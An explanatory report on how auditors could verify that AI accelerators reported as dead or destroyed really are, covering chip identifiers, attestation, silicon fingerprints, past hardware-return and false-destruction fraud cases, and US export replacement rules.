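Anyone with a camera can read a module's label, even if the module burned out years ago. Labels are almost as easy to fake, on whole servers as well as on modules. A laboratory can compare a label's material, print and position with those of genuine modules' labels, and look for traces of old adhesive. At best, these checks show that the label belongs to the board.

NVIDIA's data-center boards also store configuration data, normally including the serial number, in a small memory chip that holds its contents without power. If the GPU no longer responds, a technician can connect a reader directly to the memory chip, though the laboratory would probably need NVIDIA's help to interpret the data. A match between the label and the memory is better evidence than the label alone, because a forger would have to change both. But both numbers belong to the board, so neither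 identifies the die.

### Numbers fused into the die

A fused identifier stays with the silicon. During manufacture, test equipment sends a current through selected microscopic links in the die, which permanently changes their resistance. Each link represents a 0 or a 1. When the chip powers up, a circuit senses the links and copies the number to where firmware can read it.

That reading needs power, a working sensing circuit and a way to send the number off the chip. A failed voltage regulator on the board can prevent the reading even when the links are undamaged. The easiest way to identify a module that won't boot may therefore be to repair it. The laboratory could replace the regulator, or move the package to a known-good board as commercial repairers do. If the die starts, the laboratory can read its number and also knows that the chip was not permanently dead.

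The manufacturer may also be able to identify a dead chip through the test connections built into its die. Chipmakers use these connections to check dies before packaging, and some may work on a chip that can't complete its normal startup. An auditor would need the manufacturer's equipment and cooperation to use them.

If the die can't be powered, the laboratory has to read the links visually. Shavit notes that serial numbers burned into chips are often accessible physically as well as digitally. For a modern processor, this could mean removing layers of the die and photographing the links with an electron microscope. Some types of link look different after programming, while others barely change. The laboratory would also need to know where the links are and how they encode the number, which chipmakers usually keep confidential. The work destroys the die, so it should come after every other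 test. It might be practical for a few disputed chips, but not for thousands.

Even on a working chip, a fused number isn't secret, and an owner who controls the server's software could make the server report any number.

### How attestation works

Attestation solves this by having the GPU sign a message with a private key that the owner doesn't know. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system for protecting data on its GPUs, describes the exchange in detail. In simplified form, it works like this:

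1. At manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a private identity key into the GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, permanent boot code loads and checks the firmware. The GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of that firmware to create a second pair of keys, the attestation keys. The identity key signs a certificate for the public one.
3. The auditor's software collects the certificates and checks each signature up to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
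4. The auditor sends a random number, called a nonce. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and 64 measurement records, signed with the private attestation key.
5. The auditor checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.

The nonce prevents an owner from replaying an old report. NVIDIA says that Blackwell GPUs never expose the fused signing key to software, firmware or the host system, so copying the server's files wouldn't give an owner the key.

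The output can also go straight into a chip registry. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the fields in an attestation result, includes the hardware model and an identifier for the individual device. A registry should store that identifier or the identity certificate, not the attestation key, which a firmware update can change.

The same list separates the signature check from the measurement check. Some Hopper GPUs fail attestation after a fuse repair to their memory, a failure that NVIDIA says is not a security vulnerability. An auditor should still be able to verify which GPU signed the report, even though the measurements don't match.

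A GPU that can't boot never reaches step 2. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system for running AI on encrypted data in which the GPU also generates its attestation key during startup. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the ConnectX-8 network card, by comparison, has one certificate that NVIDIA writes into protected memory at manufacture. The card creates others at each boot and keeps them in memory that empties when the power goes off. A laboratory might recover the permanent certificate from a dead card, but certificates are public and anyone could have copied it, so the laboratory would need a fresh signature to show that the private key is present.

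The auditor also has to know which component signed. NVIDIA says the identity key in its GB200 switch systems, which connect GPUs to each other, can be in an internal security processor, an external one or a separate security chip. If an accelerator's board kept its key in a separate chip, that chip could still sign after the main die failed or was replaced, so the signature would identify the board rather than the die.

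An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its security, including its attestation. Shavit accepts this but argues that most such attacks leave damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from an inspector, especially if the manufacturer adds tamper-evident packaging. Ansari similarly argues for hardware that reveals tampering, because expecting hardware to resist every attack is unrealistic. Both arguments are weaker for dead chips, because a fire, a repair attempt or a careless removal could have caused the scratches and missing solder that would need explaining on a working GPU.

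An attestation report from before the failure is still useful. If the owner's systems, perhaps through fleet-tracking software, collected one each week and stored it with the usage log, the auditor would know which die produced the log and when that die last responded. The auditor would still have to match the dead chip to that record.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

No two dies are exactly alike, even from the same wafer. A physical unclonable function (PUF) turns these small differences into an identifier. The tester gives the chip an input, called the challenge, and records its output, called the response. The tester has to do this while the chip's identity is certain, then repeat a challenge later and compare the responses.

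The best-studied type uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory built into processors. Each SRAM cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and slight differences between a cell's transistors make most cells tend toward one value. The challenge therefore consists of switching on a block of memory and reading it before anything overwrites it.

Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, tested this on the SRAM of 16 Arduino boards, which carry simple microcontrollers. They switched each board on and off about 11 million times over two years. On average, 2.49% of a board's bits differed from its first reading at the start of the test, and 2.97% did after two years. Readings from different boards differed in about 47% of their bits. The figure is below 50% because 62.7% of the bits were 1s, and two unrelated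 bits with that bias differ with probability 2 × 0.627 × 0.373, or 0.468.

At these error rates, about 30 bits in a 1,000-bit response would differ on the same aged board and about 468 on a different one. An auditor could accept any response with fewer than 250 differences. If the bits were independent, the average response from a different board would be almost 14 standard deviations above that limit, so a chance match would be extremely unlikely.

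The errors increase because chips wear. While a cell holds a value, one of its transistors is switched on and slowly weakens, which reduces the imbalance that made the cell favor that value. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of chip reliability, lists this among several aging effects that make PUFs less dependable. Testers can compensate by using only the steadiest cells and adding error correction. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports error rates of 1% to 1.67% with that approach on another microcontroller, depending on the test conditions. Data-center GPUs run hotter and have far smaller transistors, so their error rates could be different, but even at 15%, the same chip would be easy to tell from a different one.

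The same approach has worked on GPUs, but only on old ones. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, read the startup memory of 17 NVIDIA GTX 295 devices, a gaming product. Repeated readings of the same memory differed by around 5%, and readings from different devices by 40–60%. After a driver update, large parts of the memory were apparently cleared before the researchers could read them, and they couldn't retrieve the data from a newer NVIDIA card at all. Clearing memory is good security practice because it prevents one program from reading another's data. An SRAM fingerprint for accelerators would therefore need NVIDIA to provide a protected way of reading the startup memory.

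Software can instead measure timing, which needs no special access. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, on 24 NVIDIA H200 accelerators rented through a cloud service. A GPU contains more than a hundred small processors, called streaming multiprocessors. The test makes them race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from one GPU to another. The challenge is a number, called a seed, that sets the delays, so a different seed produces a different fingerprint.

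The researchers ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs to register the GPU and the other two to identify it. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a lower bound of 98.5%.

Registering a GPU this way takes less than half a minute, with eight runs of 2.9 seconds each. Whether the fingerprints stay distinct in a large fleet is unknown, as 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs, compared with about 5 billion for 100,000 GPUs. Checking a claimed death is easier than searching the whole fleet, because the owner has said which chip it is and the auditor needs to compare it with only one entry. But Tee and Happel didn't test whether the fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes or years of use.

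A second method measures how long each streaming multiprocessor takes to fetch data from the GPU's shared cache. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, compared two L40 data-center GPUs. Their average delays were nearly identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern of delays across the multiprocessors differed enough to tell the two GPUs apart every time. The pattern stayed the same during an hour at full load.

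Two GPUs are too few to show that every L40 has its own pattern. The L40's die has 144 streaming multiprocessors, of which NVIDIA switches off two, and Alpay and Başaran think that which two are off may account for part of the difference between the GPUs' patterns. If any two could be off, there would be 10,296 combinations, so many L40s in a fleet of 100,000 would share one and could be distinguished only by other variation in the silicon.

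Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, applied cache and memory timing to five rented GPUs, including an H200 and a B200. The timing pattern of one, a consumer RTX 5090, barely changed over six hours at full load. They tested whether the method could tell GPUs apart by comparing two different products, so the test doesn't show that it can distinguish two GPUs of the same model, as they acknowledge. The timings also showed that the B200's package contains two dies, with 74 active streaming multiprocessors on each. A registry has to record which die in such a package carries the fused identifier, or record both identifiers if each die has one. Otherwise, a repairer with the right equipment might reuse the die that the registry doesn't track.

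An older experiment on consumer hardware most closely resembles identifying a chip after a repair. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, identified computers and phones by timing graphics tasks in a web browser. They tested 88 devices in groups of the same type. Accuracy reached 95.8% among ten computers with NVIDIA GTX 1650 cards, where guessing would give 10%, but only 63.7% among 23 computers with one kind of Intel graphics. When they swapped the processors of two computers, the fingerprint followed the processor. If a repair shop moved an accelerator's package to a new board, the fingerprint would presumably follow the package.

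SRAM and timing fingerprints both require a chip that powers up, and timing tests also need most of the GPU to work. A fault might also alter the fingerprint. For example, if a repair disables a memory channel, the timings could change enough that the GPU no longer matches its own recorded fingerprint.

### Examining a chip without power

Surface imaging doesn't require a working chip. Circuit boards have a woven glass texture, slightly misaligned holes and irregular solder joints, and package surfaces have small random marks. A high-resolution photograph can record these features as a fingerprint, and software can compare it with a later photograph. For an accelerator, the most useful image would show both the package and the board around it, because it could reveal whether someone had replaced one of them.

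The heat sink covers the package during normal use, and removing it leaves thermal paste and sometimes scratches on the surfaces that the laboratory wants to compare. Years of heat can also discolor the board. A trial on accelerators would have to photograph modules when new and again after failure, and include enough of them to measure how often the software accepts the wrong module or rejects the right one. Good results on small, clean components wouldn't establish either rate for accelerators.

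Laboratories that look for counterfeit electronics already examine chips without power. Counterfeiters commonly take used chips from scrap boards, sand off the markings and print new ones. Inspectors wipe the surface with solvent to see whether the print comes off, and look under a microscope for sanding marks. X-rays show the size of the die and its connections, which inspectors compare with those of a genuine part. Acoustic microscopes use ultrasound to find layers that have separated inside the package. If the chip works, electrical tests can reveal wear.

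Most of these techniques were developed to help counterfeit inspectors check whether parts much smaller and simpler than an AI accelerator are genuine and new. An auditor already expects a failed H100 to be used, and a substituted H100 may also be genuine. X-rays could still show that the supposed GPU is another model, or that the package contains no die. They might also show signs of fresh soldering under the package, which would suggest that someone had replaced it. A legitimate repair would leave the same signs, so the laboratory would need the module's service record to interpret them.

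An X-ray could identify an individual module if the manufacturer had taken one when the module was new. Solder joints contain small bubbles whose size and position vary, and a matching pattern would be good evidence that the package had never left its board. But heat and mechanical stress can change the joints, so the method would need testing on modules that had spent years in service.

### Which identifiers survive

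In the table below, "tested" means an experiment described above covered the condition on some kind of processor. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the identifier works. The removed-package column assumes the board and package are undamaged but separate.

| Identifier | Will not boot | Die cracked | Package removed | Shredded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Readable (inferred) | Readable (inferred) | Stays with the board (inferred) | Probably lost (inferred) |
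| Number in board memory | Readable with separate equipment if the memory works (inferred) | Same (inferred) | Stays with the board (inferred) | Lost unless the memory chip survives (inferred) |
| Fused identifier | Readable after a repair, or perhaps by microscope (inferred) | Perhaps by microscope if the crack missed the links (inferred) | Stays with the die (inferred) | Perhaps on one fragment, but very hard to find (inferred) |
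| Attestation key | Usable only after a repair (inferred) | Normally unusable (inferred) | Usable on another compatible board (inferred) | Unusable (inferred) |
| SRAM or timing fingerprint | Measurable only after a repair (inferred) | Normally not measurable (inferred) | Follows the processor to another computer (tested on two desktop processors) | Not measurable (inferred) |
| Surface image | Comparable with an earlier image (inferred) | Partly comparable (inferred) | Comparable separately for board and package (inferred) | Probably lost (inferred) |

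Only one of the 24 entries is based on a direct test, and that test didn't involve an AI accelerator. The fingerprint experiments on accelerators all used working chips. A useful next study would test what each method could still read from a few hundred modules that had failed in service, and check the results against the manufacturer's records.

Of the possible conditions, a cracked die is the most useful to a cheating owner, who could put another module's cracked die on the missing chip's board. The label and the board memory would both match, and attestation and timing tests would be impossible. An X-ray might show that someone had resoldered the package, but the owner could explain that as a failed repair. To expose the substitution, the laboratory would have to read the number fused into the cracked die or compare the package with an image of the original taken before the failure.

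An auditor should send cracked dies to the laboratory more often than dies from modules with a burned-out power circuit, because the latter may still start on another board. The chip's maker could make laboratory examinations much easier by photographing each package before attaching the heat sink and storing the image with the identifier in the die's fuses. It could also engrave a unique code on the die, large enough to read under an ordinary microscope. A forger might be able to grind off the code and engrave another, but any marks that differed from the factory's could reveal the forgery.

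## Court cases and audits of false returns and false destruction

Makers of phones and network equipment have long dealt with forged serial numbers and substituted parts. Court papers, regulators' orders and inspectors' reports describe people who returned fake devices as broken genuine ones, and contractors who supplied destruction paperwork for equipment that later went back into use. None of the hardware was an AI accelerator, but the claims and records resemble those an auditor would see when an owner reports a chip dead.

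### Broken phones with genuine serial numbers

Between May 2017 and September 2019, Haotian Sun, Pengfei Xue and several accomplices took counterfeit iPhones to Apple stores and authorized repair shops around Washington, D.C., hoping to get genuine replacements. The fakes came from Hong Kong with false serial numbers and false IMEI numbers, which identify phones on mobile networks. The group submitted more than 6,000 of them and cost Apple more than $2.5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Multimillion Dollar Scheme to Defraud Apple Inc. out of 6,000 iPhones*. A jury convicted both men in 2024, and the judge sentenced Sun to 57 months in prison and Xue to 54.

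Another group ran the same fraud around Los Angeles from 2015 to 2024. Its fakes carried the identifying numbers of real devices still under warranty, according to the IRS's *Two Chinese nationals sentenced to federal prison for leading Trans-Pacific $16.2 million* (2026). Looking up such a number in Apple's records would have turned up a genuine phone that qualified for replacement. Apple lost at least $16.2 million. In August 2026, a judge sentenced the two leaders to 78 and 57 months in prison.

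The real phones were still with their owners, so if Apple marked each number as returned after an exchange, its records would have listed working phones as gone. A chip owner could also put another company's serial number on a dead module, but a registry would then receive two conflicting reports about one chip. The owner would be less likely to be caught if it used the number of its own missing chip, because nobody else would report that chip.

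In Oregon, Quan Jiang imported more than 2,000 inoperable fake iPhones in about two years and exchanged roughly 1,500 for genuine ones worth about $600 each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Trafficking Counterfeit IPhones from Hong Kong*. It also helped him that the phones didn't work. An Apple representative explained, in a court document quoted in MacRumors' *Man Who Tricked Apple into Replacing 1,500 Fake iPhones Pleads Guilty* (2019), that store technicians can't immediately examine or repair a phone that won't power on, so they start a replacement. A dead accelerator likewise can't respond to an attestation request, which would be the quickest way to expose a substitute.

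Apple rejected 1,576 of the claims in the Jiang case, about as many as it accepted, according to KSL's *Chinese man guilty of defrauding Apple out of 1,500 iPhones*. In June 2017, Apple's lawyers sent Jiang a warning letter at an address in Corvallis linked to 150 warranty claims. He didn't reply, and the packages from Hong Kong continued until February 2018.

Some stores also began to recognize Sun from his repeated visits and refuse his phones, according to *United States of America v. Haotian Sun* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals judgment that upheld both men's convictions. He had taken ten phones to five stores the day before the return that led to his mail-fraud conviction.

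Sun argued on appeal that prosecutors hadn't proved that the two phones in that return were fake. The judges ruled that prosecutors didn't have to, because the mailing only had to be a step in the fraud, and at least 74 phones from a single batch were fake. An auditor could use the same kind of evidence to show that an owner runs a dishonest scheme, but not to establish whether a particular chip is dead.

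The D.C. Circuit cites trial testimony that Sun and an accomplice also traveled to an Apple repair depot in Texas to "find an insider". A vendor's receiving entry is probably the best record of a returned accelerator, but a bribed depot worker could log a module that never arrived.

### Replacements sent before the return

The network equipment maker Cisco sent some customers a replacement part before receiving the broken one, as NVIDIA does for its DGX servers. In March 2007 the FBI arrested two men for allegedly exploiting this. *Cisco Loses Over $10M in Two Fraud Cases* (Musich, 2007) reported the figures from the criminal complaints. The table adds a later case from the IRS's *Texas man sentenced for defrauding Cisco Systems and other companies* (2022).

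| Person | Period | Replacements from Cisco | Items sent back | Items that matched the claim |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Michael Kyereme (alleged) | 2002–2007 | about 280 | 132 | 33 |
| Michael Daly (alleged) | 2003–2007 | 700 | 11 | 1 |
| Vaughn Simon and accomplices | 2014–2017 | 209 | 0 | 0 |

Kyereme was a contractor for the city of Newark and ordered parts under the city's support contract. Cisco never received 148 of the supposedly broken parts, and another 99 returns were different parts. Cisco's records should have shown this, but the orders continued for more than four years. Cisco was receiving 3,300 service requests a day by then, so Daly's 700 requests were about as many as it received in five hours. He had also spread them over 165 contracts, using invented companies and rented mailboxes in 39 states. The FBI caught Daly by hiding a tracking device in a replacement part.

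Simon obtained valid serial numbers for hardware he didn't own and made up faults that support staff couldn't fix by troubleshooting. Of his 284 false claims to Cisco, 209 (74%) succeeded. Cisco's investigators spotted the fraud and contacted the FBI. A judge sentenced Simon to 15 months.

All three left a gap that anyone comparing shipments with returns could have found. Iheanyi Frank Chinasa and Robert Chambliss tried to hide such a gap. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison for Defrauding Cisco Systems* (2011), Chinasa made counterfeit network equipment, which the two men sent to Cisco in place of the supposedly failed parts. Cisco's record of returns would have matched its shipments until someone there examined the hardware. The judge sentenced Chinasa to seven years and ordered the two to repay $18.8 million.

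Under its current terms, NVIDIA would catch someone like Daly sooner, because it sends an invoice for a missing return after ten days. But Cisco had lost money in these cases, which gave it a reason to pursue the people involved. If an owner who is hiding a GPU pays the invoice, the vendor has no loss to investigate.

### Certificates for equipment that came back into use

In 2014 Apple hired GEEP Canada, a recycler in Barrie, Ontario, to destroy old devices within 45 days of receiving them and issue certificates of destruction. Apple recorded the serial number of each device it shipped. Between January 2015 and December 2017 it sent GEEP 531,966 iPhones, 25,673 iPads and 19,277 watches, according to *Apple sues Ontario electronics recycling firm, claiming it stole nearly 100,000 products* (Schwartz, 2020).

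Apple later compared those serial numbers with devices on mobile networks in China and found at least 99,975 matches, according to AppleInsider's *Apple mysteriously drops $23 million lawsuit against recycler accused of stealing iPhones*. That is about 17% of the devices it had shipped. The true number was probably higher, since Wi-Fi-only iPads never appear on a mobile network.

According to court records cited by Resource Recycling (2020), Apple believed employees got the devices out by moving them out of the cameras' view, adjusting the books to account for the missing weight, and labeling outgoing shipments as copper bearings. GEEP then issued certificates for the devices it had sold. According to Apple's claim, many of the devices were broken when GEEP received them, and later buyers repaired them before resale.

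GEEP accepted that the thefts had happened but blamed three "rogue employees", whom it sued along with the alleged buyer. Apple said senior managers were involved. No court decided who was right. The case was dismissed "without costs" in January 2025 at Apple's request, according to MacTech's *Lawsuit battle between Apple and GEEP Canada mysteriously disappears* (2025).

The suit also shows that weight is a poor check. Apple said that at least 11,766 pounds of devices had left the plant without being destroyed, and that GEEP had confirmed this figure. At roughly 130 grams each, that would be about 41,000 iPhones, fewer than half the number that appeared on Chinese networks. Apple could measure the larger loss only because it had a serial number for every device and access to a later record that GEEP didn't control.

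Morgan Stanley Smith Barney, the bank's brokerage business, had less evidence when it closed two data centers in 2016. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), which the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, the firm had hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data. The movers first used a specialist contractor that logged each device in a database, which Morgan Stanley could have checked at any time but never did.

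The movers soon dropped the specialist and sold equipment to another company, which assumed someone had already wiped it. The buyer issued "certificates of indemnification", which stated only that it had taken possession of the equipment and the risk of loss. The movers forwarded them to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction, and nobody there reviewed them. Morgan Stanley also paid for wiping that never took place. In all, the movers sold about 4,900 pieces of equipment, including hard drives with customer data.

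In October 2017 an IT consultant in Oklahoma told Morgan Stanley by email that he had bought some of its drives in an online auction and could read the data on them. Most of the missing drives have not been recovered. The firm paid a $35 million penalty.

A careful reader of the certificates in the Morgan Stanley case could have caught this early, because they carried the letterhead of a company the bank had never approved and didn't mention destruction. Problems in GEEP's paperwork were harder to spot, because the employees who allegedly took the devices could also alter the records. A dishonest chip owner would want false paperwork that is just as hard to detect, and would also choose the contractor who produces it.

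### Hidden trackers

The Basel Action Network (BAN), the environmental group behind the e-Stewards certification, hides trackers in old equipment and hands it in for recycling, so it doesn't have to rely on recyclers' records. For its best-known US study, BAN put 205 trackers in printers and monitors. Of the first 200, 65 left the country, mostly for Asia, according to MIT Senseable City Lab's *Tracking E-Waste Across the World*.

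Recycling Today reported BAN's own headline figure, that 40% of the printers and monitors delivered for recycling went abroad. The gap may arise because BAN also gave some equipment to charities. BAN's director, Puckett (2016), wrote that 45% of the 168 recycling companies the trackers reached were part of a chain that ended in export. Some of those companies may only have passed equipment to an exporter.

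Exports were much less common in a European study, accounting for 19 of 314 tracked items, or 6%, according to the Basel Action Network's *Watchdog Group Uses GPS Trackers to Discover Illegal Electronic Waste Exports* (2019). BAN judged 11 of those exports very likely illegal. For this study, BAN took most of the items to government-approved collection points, which could explain part of the difference.

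In 2014, BAN used an earlier set of trackers to discover that Total Reclaim, the largest electronics recycler in the US Northwest, was secretly exporting hazardous waste. Its owners had promised customers that they wouldn't export such waste to developing countries, but from 2008 to 2015 they shipped at least 8.3 million pounds of mercury-containing monitors to Hong Kong, where workers smashed them apart without protection. Proper disposal would have cost about $2.6 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners of Northwest's Largest Electronics Recycling Firm Sentenced to Prison*. After BAN told the owners what it had found, they altered hundreds of shipping records to hide the exports. A judge sentenced each owner to 28 months in prison.

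The Basel Action Network (BAN) had certified Total Reclaim before catching the company with trackers. In BAN's *NW's Largest E-Recycling Business Was A Fraud, Rules Federal Judge*, Puckett says the owners used false documents to pass its audits.

In October 2025 BAN published another investigation, which found at least ten US companies exporting used electronics to Asia and the Middle East (Fortune, 2025). EWASA's *New BAN Report Reveals Ongoing e-Waste Exports to Asia* notes that eight of the ten held R2v3 certification. BAN has an interest in criticizing R2v3, which competes with BAN's e-Stewards certification. The investigation didn't accuse the companies of specific crimes (Resource Recycling, 2025), and exporting used equipment can be legal, so it is better evidence of where the equipment went than of any violation.

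An auditor could test a recycler in the same way by hiding trackers in a few failed modules. This would be a good check on a contractor that steals from honest customers, but it would do little against an owner who reports a working GPU as shredded and never sends it to the recycler.

### Parts removed from a tracked machine

The FBI collects old computers and drives at a central facility for destruction. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Notification of Concerns Identified in the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Inventory Management* (2024) describes an inventory gap that inspectors found while auditing a contract there. FBI staff put a property label on the chassis of each computer or server and tracked that number, but they did not label the hard drive inside, so the inventory system stopped tracking the drive once someone removed it.

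Field offices didn't always state how many loose drives were in the boxes they sent, so the receiving team couldn't compare the number shipped with the number received. Computers sometimes arrived with no drive, and staff didn't ask why. The team put loose drives, including some that held secret information, on pallets marked "non-accountable". In October 2023 the inspectors saw a pallet dated January 2022 with torn wrapping and open boxes of drives. At least one camera wasn't working, and 395 people had access to the building. A supervisor and a contractor confirmed that they wouldn't notice if someone took drives from a pallet.

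The inspectors didn't report any stolen drives, but neither they nor the FBI could have shown from those records that all the drives were there.

A GPU module could go missing the same way. Suppose an operator tracks its servers by chassis number, and a technician removes and keeps one of eight modules before the server goes to a recycler. The shipping papers list one server, the recycler receives one, and both sides sign. If the recycler treats incomplete machines as the FBI's team did, nobody asks about the missing module.

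Operators have more reason to track a GPU than a hard drive, because a used H100 can sell for $25,000 or more. FBI policy treated internal drives as expendable, but few companies would treat a new accelerator that way. However, once the owner writes off a module as failed, it may have no value in the company's accounts, and staff could stop tracking it just when an auditor needs to know where it is.

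The FBI agreed to fix the problem and told the inspectors that field offices would enter each removed drive into the inventory system by serial number before shipping it. The same rule would suit accelerators, with a separate entry for each module as soon as it leaves the server.

Both parties also have to record the same serial number for each device. In 2017 Morgan Stanley had the same moving company retire 61 servers in Weehawken, New Jersey. The movers supplied a certificate for the servers, but Morgan Stanley's policy required an entry for each of the 244 hard drives inside. When a new certificate arrived, its serial numbers didn't match Morgan Stanley's records, which led to an internal review. According to the SEC, each drive carried several serial numbers, and the two companies had written down different ones. By then the drives no longer existed, so nobody could check them. Information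 from the manufacturers eventually showed the numbers on the certificate belonged to Morgan Stanley's drives.

Accelerators carry several numbers too, so an honest owner could face the same suspicion as Morgan Stanley's movers and might need the manufacturer's help to clear it up.

### What exposed the false claims

| Case | Record that supported the claim | How the problem came out | Earlier warning in the records |
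|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit iPhones | Serial numbers, some from real phones under warranty | Repeated claims by the same people, and examination of the phones | Many claims from one address |
| Cisco parts | Valid contracts or serial numbers | Internal investigation, and in one case a tracker | Missing or mismatched returns |
| GEEP Canada | Certificates and altered weights | Phones active on Chinese networks | Irregular destruction documents, which Apple found during its audit |
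| Morgan Stanley, 2016 | Forwarded certificates | A buyer read the drives | Wrong company and wrong type of certificate |
| Total Reclaim | Falsified shipping documents | Hidden trackers | None reported |
| FBI drives | Inventory of computer chassis | Inspectors visited the site | No count of loose drives |

Paperwork was good for finding missing equipment when someone checked it. The missing Cisco parts were one example. In another, Morgan Stanley compared its inventory with its disposal records and found that 42 network devices from its branches were missing. A chip ledger would be a cheap way to catch this kind of error.

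False documents were much harder to detect on paper when they showed equipment going to the right place. The evidence against GEEP and Total Reclaim came from phone networks and trackers that the recyclers didn't control. Apple's claim and BAN's tracking data also identified specific devices, so the companies couldn't blame a counting error.

A stolen iPhone is worth little to a buyer who can't connect it to a mobile network, and connecting it exposes it. Accelerators don't depend on a comparable network, so a hidden GPU can run for years in a data center that never contacts the chip's maker. Diverted accelerators are also less likely to be discovered by chance. The Oklahoma consultant had bought his drives openly and had no reason to keep quiet, unlike a company that knowingly buys diverted accelerators.

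False claims can also last for years. The Los Angeles group operated for more than eight years, and Total Reclaim exported monitors for about six before BAN discovered the exports using trackers. If a false claim about an accelerator lasted that long, the chip could do most of its useful work before anyone noticed.

### What the known cases leave out

These cases were all discovered, and large schemes are more likely to be discovered. Suppose each false claim has a one in 1,000 chance of starting an investigation, independently of the others. A group that makes 6,000 false claims, as Sun and Xue's did, then has a 99.8% chance of being investigated, while someone who makes 50 has about a 5% chance. Court records would be full of large schemes even if small ones were far more common.

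This makes it impossible to estimate from the number of prosecutions how many vendor returns or certificates are false. It also biases what is known about how fraudsters behave. The known fraudsters often went back to the same stores, reused addresses or sold large quantities of hardware. A chip owner who needed to hide 20 accelerators could avoid doing any of these things.

BAN's studies come closer to measuring a rate because BAN chose the equipment before knowing where it would go. But BAN didn't pick recyclers at random, and old monitors are a poor guide to accelerators. Recyclers export monitors to avoid the cost of handling toxic waste, whereas a failed GPU is attractive because someone may be able to repair and sell it. The FBI audit also began without a report of theft, but it covered only one facility.

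The Cisco cases are probably the closest match to data-center accelerators. Most of the parts in Daly's requests had a list price of $16,500, and Cisco supplied them under business support contracts. Apple, by contrast, exchanged phones in stores for people it didn't know. A buyer of thousands of GPUs can't easily hide its identity by renting a mailbox, and NVIDIA asks for diagnostic files before it approves a return. But a large customer can produce convincing logs, and the vendor might hesitate to accuse it.

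Accelerators are also harder to counterfeit than phones. A workshop can build a fake phone that never has to turn on, but a fake H100 would need a large die and memory stacks inside its package to pass an X-ray inspection. A cheat doesn't need a fake, however, because genuine broken H100s already pass through repair shops.

The best-known prosecution involving AI hardware, the 2026 indictment over Supermicro servers, concerns illegal exports rather than chips falsely reported as dead. The lack of a case about false reports is weak evidence that owners are honest, because no general rule yet requires them to report dead accelerators to a regulator. They have therefore had little reason to lie to one, and nobody has been comparing their claims with what happened to the chips.

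## Export rules and end-use checks

US export law comes closest to a chain-of-custody rule for failed, returned and destroyed accelerators. A company that ships a replacement part abroad may have to destroy the old one or get it back, and US officials visit some foreign buyers to check that exported goods are still where they should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs both the replacement rule and the visits to keep controlled goods away from unauthorized users.

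### Replacement parts under License Exception RPL

An exporter normally needs a BIS license to send an advanced AI chip to a restricted country. A license exception lets an exporter who meets set conditions skip the application. The exception for repairs is License Exception RPL, section 740.10 of the Export Administration Regulations. *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), gives the text in force on 13 August 2026.

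License Exception RPL lets an exporter replace a defective or worn part, one for one, in equipment that reached its owner lawfully. The definition of a part includes a printed circuit board with components mounted on it, which fits a GPU module well. A baseboard with eight modules is harder to classify, because the definition excludes major subsystems made of several such assemblies. The new part must not improve the machine's performance, so a supplier could replace a failed H100 with another H100 but not with an H200, which has more and faster memory.

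Under License Exception RPL, the old part must "either be destroyed abroad or returned promptly" to whoever supplied the replacement, or to a foreign firm controlled by that supplier. RPL sets no deadline in days for parts. It also doesn't specify a method of destruction, so an owner who drilled through the heat sink but missed the die could believe it had complied.

The RPL exception also does not allow exporters to build up stocks of spares abroad. They may only replenish a stock that BIS has already authorized, as the customer uses the spares for repairs. This would help an auditor, because every spare shipped under RPL should correspond to one failed module.

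Separate conditions apply to whole machines, such as servers. The exporter can replace a defective server but not one that has worn out from normal use. For most destinations, the exporter can charge only for transport and labor. By shipping the replacement, the exporter also commits to destroying the old server or getting it back, before the new one leaves or promptly afterwards.

These conditions conflict with services like Dell's that let a customer keep a failed GPU. If the replacement crossed a border under RPL, locking the old module in a cage would not count as destroying or returning it. RPL also pushes the owner to destroy or ship failed chips quickly, before an auditor can examine a sample. BIS could fix this by treating a sealed module awaiting inspection as already returned.

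### Which countries and which chips

RPL's conditions depend on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and some countries belong to several. Group B covers most US trading partners, including Singapore and Malaysia. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, including China, and Group E:1 contains countries the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism.

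| Destination | Parts, such as a GPU module | Whole equipment, such as a server |
|---|---|---|
| Group B | One-for-one | Free replacement if defective |
| Group D:1 except China | One-for-one | Same, within the warranty or 12 months of shipment, whichever is shorter |
| China | One-for-one | Free replacement if defective, with no 12-month limit |
| Group E:1 | None for aircraft or equipment controlled for national security | None |

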